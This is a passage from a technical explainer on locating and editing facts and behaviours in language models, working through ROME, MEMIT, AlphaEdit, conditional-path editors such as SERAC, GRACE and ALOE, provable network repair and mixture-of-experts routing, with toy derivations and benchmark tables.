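The researchers then asked whether knowing the place helps when one changes the weights. They fine-tuned each model twice on the same corrected examples with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that trains small matrices added to the existing ones. One version trained only a band of layers around the located site, and the other trained all layers. On Qwen2.5-3B, the band was 8 of 36 layers. To pass, a model had to need at most half as many corrections as before, halve a combined measure of the supervisor's workload, keep asking when a request really was ambiguous, and lose no more than five points on a general test. The number of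 runs that passed was:

| Model | Located band only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On Qwen, training only the located band of layers was clearly better than training all of them. Both reduced unnecessary questions about equally well, but training all the layers also stopped the model from asking some questions it should have asked. On gemma, training all the layers was better. With only the band trained, gemma never asked anything, however ambiguous the request. Overall, training only the band passed in 4 of 13 runs, and training all the layers passed in 9.

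Zavattari and colleagues tried to predict which approach would suit a model. In Qwen, the direction for asking was nearly perpendicular to a direction for general question-asking style, while in gemma the two overlapped. The researchers guessed that a narrow change works when the directions are separate. They recorded a prediction that it would work in OLMo-3, where the directions were even more separate than in Qwen, but the opposite happened. They next considered the depth of the located site, reasoning that a site in the middle leaves later layers more room to undo the change. The two rules gave opposite predictions for Phi-4, and the result contradicted both. The researchers had agreed in advance when to stop, and they did not fit a third rule.

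Widening the band of trained layers on gemma gives a hint about what goes wrong. With three layers, the model couldn't learn the corrections at all. With 8 to 12, it learned to stop asking altogether. It needed 18 of its 26 layers to learn to act when the request was clear and ask when it wasn't. Training 8 to 12 layers affected behaviour more broadly than training 18, presumably because "never ask" is a simpler rule to learn than "ask only when necessary". These are small models on an artificial task, and fine-tuning is less precise than a calculated edit. Still, the located layer controlled the decision in all five families, but training around it was reliable in just one. In an executable, by contrast, a patcher who finds the instruction that makes a decision can normally expect to change the decision there.

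The researchers on the same project first planned to study a fault in which models asked a question, received the answer and then asked again. It occurred in 45–67% of episodes. Before searching the network, they checked the program around it and found that the program left the model's earlier question out of the next prompt. Including the question eliminated the fault in both models they tested. Training all of Qwen's layers later brought the fault back in 9–15% of episodes, this time because of changes to the weights.

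## Overwriting weights: the rank-one edit worked through

A changed instruction has no effect until the processor reaches it, which is much of the reason a patch stays local. A model, by contrast, multiplies a weight matrix with a vector for every token it processes, so anyone who overwrites the matrix has to limit the effect through arithmetic. The simplest case is ROME, which Meng and colleagues built to follow up their causal traces. Its update fits on one line, and many later methods are variations on it.

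### Keys and values

ROME changes the second matrix, $W$, of one MLP block. The input to $W$ is the key, $k$, a vector of the activations of all the block's neurons at one token. The output, $Wk$, is the value. In Llama 3 8B, a key has 14,336 numbers and a value has 4,096. Benz and colleagues point out that some researchers instead call each neuron's row a key and its column a value. In ROME, the activations of all the neurons together form one key, so there is no limit to the number of possible keys.

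Suppose an editor wants a model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME needs three things:

- **The key $k_*$ stands for the subject.** ROME runs the model on 20 short random texts, each followed by "Space Needle", and averages the activations at the last token of the name. The random texts matter because activations depend on what came before. Without them, the overall score in one test fell from 89.2 to 86.1.
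- **The value $v_*$ makes the model answer "Paris".** ROME replaces the block's output at that token with a trial vector and adjusts the vector by gradient descent, in at most 20 steps, until "Paris" is a likely answer. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower. The weights stay the same during this search.
- **The matrix $C$ describes ordinary keys.** It is the sum of $kk^\top$ over 100,000 keys collected from Wikipedia text, and it records which neurons tend to be active together. The editor computes it once for each layer.

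With $C$ ready, an edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

The key identifies only the subject, because at the end of "The Space Needle" the model has not yet processed "is in downtown". The same $v_*$ therefore has to work for every question about the tower. The edit also works in only one direction, so changing how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" takes a separate edit.

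### Deriving the update

Let the columns of $K$ be the sampled keys, so that $C = KK^\top$. ROME looks for a change $\Delta$ that gives the new value exactly and otherwise disturbs the matrix's outputs as little as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \|\Delta K\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (W+\Delta)k_* = v_*$$

The quantity to minimise is the sum of the squared changes to the outputs for all the sampled keys. The standard method for a constrained minimum, Lagrange multipliers, introduces an unknown column vector $\Lambda$ and gives

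$$\Delta C = \Lambda k_*^\top, \quad\text{so}\quad \Delta = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

Putting this into the constraint shows that $\Lambda$ is the gap $v_* - Wk_*$ divided by the number $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$. The edited matrix is therefore

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

Meng and colleagues reach the same formula by assuming that training made $W$ the best possible fit to an older set of keys and values. The derivation above doesn't need that assumption, because it only compares the matrix's outputs before and after the edit.

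The change is a column times a row, hence "rank-one", although it usually alters nearly all of the matrix's numbers. The column $v_* - Wk_*$ is the direction in which outputs move. The row determines how far they move. For any other key $k$, the output shifts by

$$W'k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The fraction measures how much $k$ overlaps with $k_*$. It is 1 for $k_*$ itself, and it can be zero, negative or greater than 1 for other keys. The factor $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which ordinary keys are large, so neurons active in almost any text count for less.

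### The edit in two dimensions

Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that before the edit every output equals its input. The edit should turn the output for $k_* = (1, 0)$ into $v_* = (0, 1)$. The gap is $(-1, 1)$, the denominator is 1, and the overlap of any input is just its first coordinate:

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

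| Input | Overlap | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | (0.96, 0.28) | (0, 1.24) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The input (0, 1) is perpendicular to the edited key, so its output stays the same. The output for (0.6, 0.8) shifts by 60% of the change intended for the key.

### Exact addresses and partial overlap

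The jump that a patcher writes at 0x100000ef6 sends the processor to the trampoline only when it reaches that exact address. Executing similar code elsewhere doesn't partially trigger the jump. A weight edit, by contrast, is always active, and its effect is proportional to the overlap.

This is also why an edit can generalise. A new wording gives the subject a slightly different key, perhaps (0.96, 0.28) instead of (1, 0), and that key still receives 96% of the change. If the edit acted only on an exact match, it would fail on almost every rewording. But the same formula also applies 60% of the change to (0.6, 0.8), which might be the key of a different tower that really is in Seattle. This is leakage, and it differs from generalisation only in that the editor didn't want the input to change.

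A shifted value doesn't always change the answer, because later layers can cancel the shift or the highest-scoring token can stay the same. Suppose the larger output coordinate decides the answer in the example. The input (0.6, 0.8) gives the second answer both before and after the edit, even though its output has moved. The input (0.8, 0.6) switches from the first answer to the second. An editor can calculate every shift in the edited layer exactly and still not know which answers will change.

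A small denominator can also magnify an edit's effect on unrelated inputs. If the edited key in the example were (0.1, 0), the denominator would be 0.01, and the overlap of (0.6, 0.8) would be 6. The edit would then move an unrelated input six times as far as the intended one. Benz and colleagues found a denominator three orders of magnitude outside the usual range in a single edit that wrecked GPT-2 XL.

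ROME usually works well for editing one fact. Meng and colleagues tested it on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements to write into a model, making each edit separately. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. The locality test checks that the old answer remains more probable than the new one for similar subjects where the old answer is correct.

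| Model | Success | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Fine-tuning also makes the new answer more probable every time, but it damages far more of the answers about similar subjects. ROME loses only three to four points on those answers.

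### Many edits across several layers

Overlap also makes edits interfere with each other. Suppose someone uses a second ROME edit to restore the output for (0.6, 0.8), which the first edit moved to (0, 1.4). The second edit's gap is (0.6, −0.6), and its key overlaps with (1, 0) by 0.6. The output for (1, 0) therefore moves from (0, 1) to (0.36, 0.64), which undoes 36% of the first edit.

Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, avoid this by computing all the edits together. Their method, MEMIT, collects the new keys as the columns of $K_1$ and the gaps between new and old values as the columns of $R$:

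$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \left(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1}$$

The term $K_1K_1^\top$ contains the overlaps between the new keys, so each edit accounts for the others. $C_0$ corresponds to ROME's $C$ and is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary keys, multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000.

ROME requires the new value to be exact. MEMIT instead minimises the total squared error over old and new keys, so every edit is a compromise between storing the new values and preserving the old ones. In the two-dimensional example, with $C_0$ equal to the identity, MEMIT would move the output for (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). A smaller constant in $C_0$ brings the output closer to the new value but preserves the old values less well.

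MEMIT also spreads the work over several layers, since earlier research had found models to be more robust when the changes to their weights are small. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8:

1. For each fact, find the vector that would make the model give the new answer if it replaced the residual stream after layer 8, at the subject's last token.
2. Edit layer 3 so that it supplies one sixth of the gap between the present stream and that vector.
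3. Run the model again, because the change to layer 3 has altered the keys in the layers above it.
4. Edit layer 4 to supply one fifth of the remaining gap, layer 5 one quarter, and so on. Layer 8 supplies whatever is left.

Each layer contributes about a sixth of the change. This works because every block adds to the same residual stream, so six small additions can replace one large one, whereas a jump instruction in a patched executable can't be split this way.

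Meng, Sharma and colleagues used MEMIT to put 10,000 facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, into GPT-J. The edited model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the questions and 89.7% of the rewordings. Its accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6%, down from 27.0% before the edits. When they applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, the model gave the new answer to only 21.0% of the questions, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 0.9%.

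### Protecting chosen inputs

ROME and MEMIT make changes to ordinary keys costly but still allow them. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to rule such changes out. Their method multiplies the change by a projection matrix $P$, which removes from any key the part that lies along protected directions. If $k$ is a protected key, then $Pk = 0$ and the edit can't move its output. For a single edit that still has to reach $v_*$ exactly, the overlap becomes

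$$\frac{k_*^\top P k}{k_*^\top P k_*}$$

Protecting (0.6, 0.8) in the example gives

$$P = \begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\1&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The output for (1, 0) is still (0, 1), and the edit no longer changes the output for (0.6, 0.8). But the input (0, 1), which the first version of the edit did not affect, now has an overlap of −0.75, and its output changes to (0.75, 0.25).

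ROME's $C$ has a weaker version of the same effect. Suppose the sample of ordinary keys contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and (0.6, 0.8) nine times. ROME then gives results between the two extremes:

| Input | Output, $C$ the identity | Output, (0.6, 0.8) sampled nine times | Output, (0.6, 0.8) protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.51, 0.89) | (0.6, 0.8) |
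| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.64, 0.36) | (0.75, 0.25) |

Protecting an input changes other outputs more when that input resembles the edited one. If the editor protects (0.96, 0.28) instead, the edit has to change the output for one input while preserving the output for another that points in almost the same direction, and the output for (0, 1) moves to (3.43, −2.43). Yet an editor often most wants to protect similar inputs, such as other towers in Seattle.

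Protecting both (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) makes the edit impossible. The input (1, 0) equals 5/3 of the first minus 4/3 of the second. Matrix multiplication preserves such sums, so keeping the outputs for those two inputs unchanged also keeps the output for (1, 0) unchanged.

The published formula for AlphaEdit has two more terms. One protects the keys of earlier edits. The other penalises large changes, so the edit falls short of $v_*$. In the example with (0.6, 0.8) protected, the edit would cover only 39% of the distance.

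### From two dimensions to thousands

With 14,336 dimensions there is much more room. Two random directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{14{,}336}$, or 0.8%, so one edit hardly moves an unrelated input. Small overlaps add up, however. If 10,000 edits had random keys and random shifts of equal size, together they would move an unrelated input by about

$$\sqrt{10{,}000/14{,}336} \approx 0.84$$

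times the shift of a single edit.

Real keys aren't random. Meng and colleagues chose similar subjects for CounterFact because they reasoned that those subjects' keys lie close to the edited subject's key, so the edit is more likely to affect them. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) argues that edits cause no interference only if the representations of different facts are perpendicular. A 14,336-dimensional space has at most 14,336 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably stores more facts than that.

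The same limit on protection applies here. Each independent protected key uses up one dimension, so 14,336 of them fill the whole space. AlphaEdit estimates what to protect from 100,000 facts. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) reports that such samples typically span the whole space, so no nonzero change can leave all of them exactly as they were.

AlphaEdit gets around this by computing how strongly the sampled keys extend in each direction (the eigenvalues of $K_0K_0^\top$, where the columns of $K_0$ are the sampled keys) and treating values below 0.01 as zero. Edits can then use the directions with values below 0.01, but the protection becomes approximate. Liu and colleagues measured how much the outputs for protected keys changed during 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. The change grew steadily and was often larger under AlphaEdit than under MEMIT. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) adds that the protection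 is also incomplete because the projection comes from a finite sample.

AlphaEdit nevertheless did much better than MEMIT when Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. It scored 98.9 for success, 94.2 for generalisation and 67.9 for locality, while MEMIT scored 65.7, 64.7 and 51.6. The unedited model's locality score was 89.5. On GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.6 for success, which left little room for improvement.

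It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the projection. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* compares versions of EMMET (a successor to ROME), MEMIT and AlphaEdit with and without a term for earlier edits. The versions without it, including AlphaEdit's, typically fail within a few hundred edits, so the projection alone can't explain why AlphaEdit keeps working over longer sequences of edits. *FisherEdit* (2026) tests the projection, the penalty on large changes and the cut-off separately.

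### Editing one neuron's output column

ROME builds its row from the activations of a whole layer. An editor can instead change the column of a single neuron. Because the activation $a_i$ of neuron $i$ scales its column, adding a vector $u$ to that column changes the block's output by

$$a_i\,u$$

In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) compare this to a steering vector, a direction added to the stream while a model runs to change its behaviour. A column edit writes the steering vector into the weights and makes it conditional on the neuron's activation. It is also a rank-one edit whose row is zero everywhere except at position $i$, so the neuron's activation takes the place of the overlap.

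Take the earlier toy neuron with the row (1, −1), and change its column from (0, 3) to (2, 3):

| Stream | Activation | Added before the edit | Added after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 1.5 | (0, 4.5) | (3, 4.5) |
| (1, 0.9) | 0.1 | (0, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.3) |
| (0.5, 2) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the last row the neuron is inactive, so the edit has no effect. This is closer to a jump than anything in ROME, although the effect is still gradual once the neuron is active.

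In many current models, a neuron that should be inactive can still add or subtract a little of the new vector. The neuron in the table sets negative sums to zero, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model that Koltcov and colleagues edited, uses a smoother function that turns −1.5 into about −0.27. Its blocks are gated, so the model multiplies this result by a second number, which can be positive or negative.

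A column edit overwrites only 1,536 of this model's 1.54 billion weights. The editor can choose what the neuron adds but not when it is active, so the method suits changes whose scope matches that of a neuron the model already has. AI agents have used it to change the general behaviour of small models, where the scope is broad anyway.

### The leading methods in 2026

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, from November 2026, treats ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit as settings of one formula with two weights, one for the new facts and one for the old. The formula becomes ROME, or EMMET, which extends ROME to many facts, as the weight on new facts grows without limit. It becomes AlphaEdit as the weight on old facts grows without limit, and MEMIT lies between these extremes.

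The paper contributes "batch-equivalent" versions for edits that arrive one at a time, which keep the original matrix and running totals of the keys and gaps. After each new edit, they compute the matrix that a joint calculation of all the edits so far would have produced. The equivalence is exact only if the editor treats each layer separately, which MEMIT's original procedure does not.

These versions have the best published scores for long sequences of edits. The table shows results after 10,000 single edits from CounterFact:

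| Model | Batch-equivalent version of | Success | Generalisation | Locality | Locality with the weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 92.5 | 71.4 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 61.5 | 11.9 | 12.0–12.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 90.2 | 59.4 | 9.2 | 10.2–10.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | MEMIT | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | not given |

The low locality scores mostly reflect a stricter test. The older CounterFact test compares the probabilities of two answers, whereas this one requires the listed answer to rank first among all tokens. Methods that leave Llama 3's weights unchanged and store the edits elsewhere score only 21.6, so a score of 20.8 indicates little loss. Because the tests differ, these figures aren't comparable with the 67.9 that Fang and colleagues reported. Generalisation is the greater weakness, since about half the rewordings fail to produce the new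 answer on Qwen3-8B.

After 6,000 edits to Llama 3, batch-equivalent MEMIT had a success rate of 96.4 on CounterFact. HSE, the strongest of the other weight-changing methods in the paper's extended comparison, had a success rate of 64.6. On zsRE the two were nearly level, with HSE at 97.8 and MEMIT at 97.7. Three older methods, MEND, PMET and RLEdit, had fallen to zero on both datasets.

The developers ran this comparison themselves, and its tables have no results for BetaEdit, which three of the same researchers published in May, or for EvoEdit and LOKI, two other 2026 methods that build on AlphaEdit's projection. The paper reports that 10,000 edits to Llama 3 took nine hours, compared with 16 for MEMIT and 18 for AlphaEdit, but that time is for a faster implementation that accumulates rounding errors. On Qwen3-8B, that implementation's success rate after 10,000 edits was 81.2, ten points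 below the figure in the table.

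## Adding a conditional path instead of overwriting

A rank-one edit affects other inputs in proportion to their overlap with the edited key. An editor can instead leave the old weights alone and add a component that acts only on inputs within the edit's scope. This is the closest counterpart to a trampoline that begins with a test. The test in a language model has to recognise a question however the user words it, whereas a program's test might compare a register with a number.

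### Four tests for whether an edit applies

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, put the test outside the model. Their system, SERAC, stores each edit as text, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson", and adds two smaller networks. A scope classifier $g$ estimates the probability that an input $x$ falls within the scope of a stored edit $z$. A counterfactual model $c$ reads the edit and the input together and answers as if the edit were true. If $z^*$ is the stored edit with the highest probability, the rule is

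$$f^*(x)=\begin{cases}c(z^*,x) & \text{if } g(z^*,x)\ge 0.5\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The faster version of the classifier turns the edit and the input into vectors and computes the probability as $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between them. The probability is 0.5 at $d = \sqrt{\ln 2} \approx 0.83$, so the test effectively checks whether the input is within a fixed radius of the edit.

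GRACE (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, *Aging with GRACE*, 2022) applies a radius inside the model, at one chosen layer. For each edit, it stores the vector that entered the layer on the input that produced the error (the key), a trained replacement for the layer's output (the value) and a radius. When a new vector reaches the layer, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the distance is less than that key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored value. Otherwise, the original layer runs.

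If a new edit is near an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE enlarges that key's radius instead of adding a key. If the answers differ, it adds a key and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys. In one test, 1,000 edits to a small question-answering model required 137 keys.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, add one neuron to the last MLP block for every token the model gets wrong. With row $r$, bias $b$ and column $u$, and an activation function that sets negative sums to zero, the block's output becomes

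$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)+\max(0,\;r\cdot h+b)\,u$$

A column edit keeps an existing neuron's activation condition, but here the editor also chooses the row and the bias, which set that condition. The neuron is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, not within a radius. Training positions the boundary by penalising the neuron for being active on up to 40,000 stored vectors from other inputs.

*ALOE*, from September 2026, gives every edit an address $v_i$, which determines where it applies, and a separate write column $u_i$, which determines what it adds:

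$$F(h)=Wh+\sum_i u_i\,\phi\!\left(\alpha_i\left(\frac{v_i\cdot h}{\lVert h\rVert}-\tau_i\right)\right)$$

Without the function $\phi$, the threshold $\tau_i$ and the rescaling of $h$, this would be a sum of ordinary rank-one edits. The function $\phi$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 with its lowest 0.001 cut off, so the gate is exactly zero when the quantity in the outer brackets is below about −6.9.

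ALOE trains the addresses on rewordings, unrelated inputs, and prompts about other facts concerning the same subject. ROME's key identifies only the subject, so it can't separate the last group from the rewordings. ALOE then sets $\tau_i$ and the steepness $\alpha_i$ so that the lowest-scoring valid example opens the gate to 0.9 and the highest-scoring invalid one leaves it shut. Finally, it calculates all the write columns together, because the gates of different edits can overlap.

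### Too narrow or too broad

An edit that changes who a model names as UK prime minister should also change its answer to "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" but not to "Who is the UK deputy PM?", even though the second question looks more like the one that was edited. In their conference slides, Mitchell and colleagues identify borderline questions like these as where edits fail in practice.

SERAC adds two networks, a scope classifier and a counterfactual model, so it is possible to see which one fails. On a set of difficult questions, the classifier recognised 98.5% of simple rewordings but only 85.5% of the harder questions within scope. The counterfactual model answered 98.7% of those harder questions correctly. In a fact-checking task, the classifier correctly rejected 70.6% of the claims that closely resembled an edit but lay outside its scope. Mitchell and colleagues give the example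 of two sentences that differ only in reporting 105,000 or 111,000 coronavirus deaths, which a classifier that represents each sentence as a single vector may not distinguish.

Distance inside a language model often reflects shared words more than shared meaning. In *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) give the example of an edit to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is". The prompt "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" is a rewording, while "The twin city of Portsmouth is" shares more of the phrasing but is about a different place. They sampled sets of an edited prompt, a rewording and a similarly phrased prompt about something else. The last was closer to the edit than the rewording was in 46% of sets for a small T5 model, 11% for Llama 2 7B and 10% for GPT-2 XL. In those cases, no radius around the edit can include the rewording and exclude the other prompt.

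Rizwan and colleagues built PENME, which trains a small network to move rewordings closer to the edit and other questions further away before measuring distance. They compared it with the older methods on 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 2 7B:

| Method | Success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 100.0 | 0.2 | 99.7 |
| SERAC | 99.2 | 65.1 | 37.2 |
| PENME | 100.0 | 90.6 | 86.9 |

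The results in GRACE's row come from a very small radius, which keeps out nearly everything, including rewordings. A larger radius would raise generalisation and lower locality. PENME handles far more rewordings than either older method, but its locality is about 13 points below GRACE's, and it was trained on rewordings of the same edits. When Rizwan and colleagues trained it on other edits and then froze it, generalisation fell to 81.8. They also found that new rewordings tend to lie further from the edit than those seen in training, while new unrelated prompts lie closer than the nearest one seen in training. A threshold that fits the training examples perfectly is therefore likely to exclude some new rewordings and admit some unrelated prompts.

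Transformer-Patcher shows the same trade-off when its added neurons are trained without the penalty for activating on other inputs. In the question-answering test, generalisation rose from 82% to 94%, but the edited model kept only 15.4% of its original accuracy on test questions, compared with 99.6% with the penalty.

ALOE ends up on the narrow side. Its developers made between 839 and 1,301 edits to each of three models with seven or eight billion weights, using three datasets. Success was between 95.5% and 99.9% in all nine combinations, and locality between 98.1% and 100%. Generalisation was only 21.7% to 47.2%. The results for Llama 2 7B show how this compares with AlphaEdit, which overwrites weights:

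| Dataset | ALOE, generalisation | ALOE, locality | AlphaEdit, generalisation | AlphaEdit, locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 28.9 | 98.2 | 12.9 | 83.8 |
| KnowEdit | 47.2 | 100.0 | 80.1 | 100.0 |
| zsRE | 46.4 | 100.0 | 89.1 | 100.0 |

On two of the three datasets, AlphaEdit preserved unrelated answers as well as ALOE did and handled many more rewordings. ALOE's advantage is that it never fails badly, whereas AlphaEdit's locality fell to between 32.5 and 57.8 on Llama 3.1 8B.

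The gates explain ALOE's low generalisation. After 839 edits to Llama 3.1, the average gate value was 0.860 for the original requests and 0.057 for rewordings, so most rewordings received almost none of the change. The calibration rule makes this likely, because an input whose score is exactly halfway between the worst valid example and the best invalid one gets a gate value of only about 0.09. Removing calibration would improve generalisation only slightly and would lower locality by 96.5 points.

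Even a test that matched every rewording would miss some consequences of an edit. Hartvigsen and colleagues mention a model edited to answer COVID instead of swine flu when asked about the latest pandemic in the United States. Its answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same, although it should now be swine flu.

### When many tests each fail rarely

A test that is almost always right can still cause trouble once there are many of them. Suppose an editor adds 1,000 paths, and each one wrongly activates on 0.01% of inputs, independently of the others. The share of inputs that meet at least one misfire is

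$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1000}\approx 0.095$$

or about 9.5%. With 10,000 paths it is 63%. To keep the share below 0.1% with 1,000 paths, each path could misfire on only about one input in a million.

Assuming that the paths misfire independently gives close to the highest possible share of inputs with a misfire. The share would be exactly 10% if no two paths ever misfired on the same input, and 0.01% if they all misfired on the same inputs. The actual share depends on how much the misfires cluster, for example on questions about famous people who are the subject of many edits. A misfire also doesn't always change the answer.

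After ALOE's 839 edits, Llama 3.1 still predicted the same next token for 96.5% of the sampled prompts outside the edits' scope. If the paths acted independently, each would have changed the prediction on about 0.004% of such prompts. Trampolines in an executable don't accumulate risk this way, because the processor reaches each one only through its own address.

### Exact conditions in networks made of linear pieces

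Some networks allow an exact condition. If every neuron sets negative sums to zero and passes positive sums on unchanged, the inputs that activate the same set of neurons form a linear region with flat sides. Within that region, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) uses this property to compute repairs with a guarantee. This is difficult because a weight affects both the values within a region and the position of its borders. In the paper's example, a network with one input has a region covering inputs from 1 to 2. Raising one weight from 1 to 2 changes the slope in that region and extends the region down to 0.5.

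The repair method duplicates the network. One copy determines which neurons are active and never changes. The other computes the output using that pattern, and the repair changes one of its layers. The output depends linearly on this change, so a standard optimisation method can find the smallest change that meets the requirement, or prove that no change to that layer will. The requirement can cover infinitely many inputs, since it is enough to check the corners of each linear region. But the guarantee covers only the specified inputs. Other inputs use the same weights, so their outputs may change too.

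Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, add a separate patch network for the faulty region instead. Their method, REASSURE, is easiest to follow in an example with two neurons:

$$y=\max(0,\,x_1+2x_2-1)+\max(0,\,2x_1-x_2)$$

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the output should lie between 0 and 2, but for (0.9, 0.9) it is 2.6. The fault occurs only in the region where both neurons are active, where $y=3x_1+x_2-1$. Adding $0.25-1.25x_1$ throughout that region corrects it. (The paper gives $-0.5x_1-0.5x_2$, which brings the maximum down to 2 but lowers the output for (0.2, 0.4) to −0.3, below the permitted range.)

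To confine the correction, REASSURE adds a support network that outputs 1 inside the region and falls quickly to 0 outside it. With the slope that Fu and Li use in the example, it reaches 0 once an input violates any of the region's inequalities by 0.1:

| Input | Position | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | inside | 3 | 2 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | inside | 2.6 | 1.725 |
| (0.48, 0.98) | just outside | 1.44 | 1.29 |
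| (0.2, 0.9) | well outside | 1 | 1 |

Fu and Li prove that the method always finds a repair and that the repaired region meets the requirement. If the slope is steep enough, regions that don't touch the repaired one don't change at all, and a neighbouring region that was correct remains correct. They tested the method on a small network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. Repairing all 87 faulty regions lowered its accuracy from 97.9% to 97.8%, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur's method lowered it to 85.6%. Each repaired region needed an average of 66 new weights, in a network that had about 3,000 weights.

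That network has three inputs, which describe the position and heading of the other aircraft, so "the intruder is near and approaching from the left" translates into a few inequalities. Nobody knows how to write such inequalities for all the ways to ask who leads Mexico. Rewording the question changes the tokens, and often their number, and will almost certainly switch some of the hundreds of thousands of neurons on or off. The reworded question then falls in a different region, so a repair with a perfect guarantee could still cover only one wording.

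Current language models aren't piecewise linear, because attention multiplies computed quantities together and many MLP blocks use smooth activation functions. One could apply the method to a later part of a network, as Fu and Li do for a large image classifier, but the edit is then guaranteed to be local only in the internal vectors, not in the inputs. For a language model, this brings back the Pittsburgh problem, in which nearby vectors may represent different questions.

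### Does a mixture of experts already contain the branch?

Models such as DeepSeek-V3 already have a conditional step, because the router sends each token to only a few experts. An editor might hope to change one expert and rely on the router to keep the edit from affecting unrelated inputs.

An expert's scope is much too broad for that. Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 of 128 experts per token in each layer, so if the router spreads the work evenly, each expert processes one token in 16. Training also gives little reason to expect the router's boundaries to follow topics or facts. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* that the training loss scores only the route the model took, and the load-balancing rule uses only overall statistics. They found that retraining just the last layer's router changed two models' results on mathematics competitions, which suggests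 that some of the original routes were poor.

The selected experts also jointly produce the layer's output. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) describes such a layer as many associative memories that the router combines differently for each token. If an expert contributes with a weight of 0.1, its output has to change by ten times the intended change in the layer's output. The edit may also have no effect on a reworded prompt if the router sends it to other experts.

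Edits can also change the routing itself. An edit in one layer alters the residual stream, which the routers in later layers read. *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026), which deals with compressing these models, describes a partly different choice of experts as the most common outcome of changing expert weights. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, measured the effect after 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B. They divided the number of experts chosen both before and after editing by the number chosen at either time. Keeping seven of eight experts gives 78%, and keeping three gives 23%. On facts that nobody had edited, the averages were:

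| Method | Layers 11–20 | Layers 21–30 | Layers 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 24.7% | 27.5% | 31.0% |
| MoEEdit without its projection | 73.6% | 73.1% | 73.5% |
| MoEEdit | 87.0% | 88.6% | 90.2% |

After fine-tuning, the later layers typically kept only three or four of their eight experts, even for facts outside the edits. MoEEdit keeps the routing stable by giving each expert a projection like AlphaEdit's, and it spreads each edit across the experts active for it.

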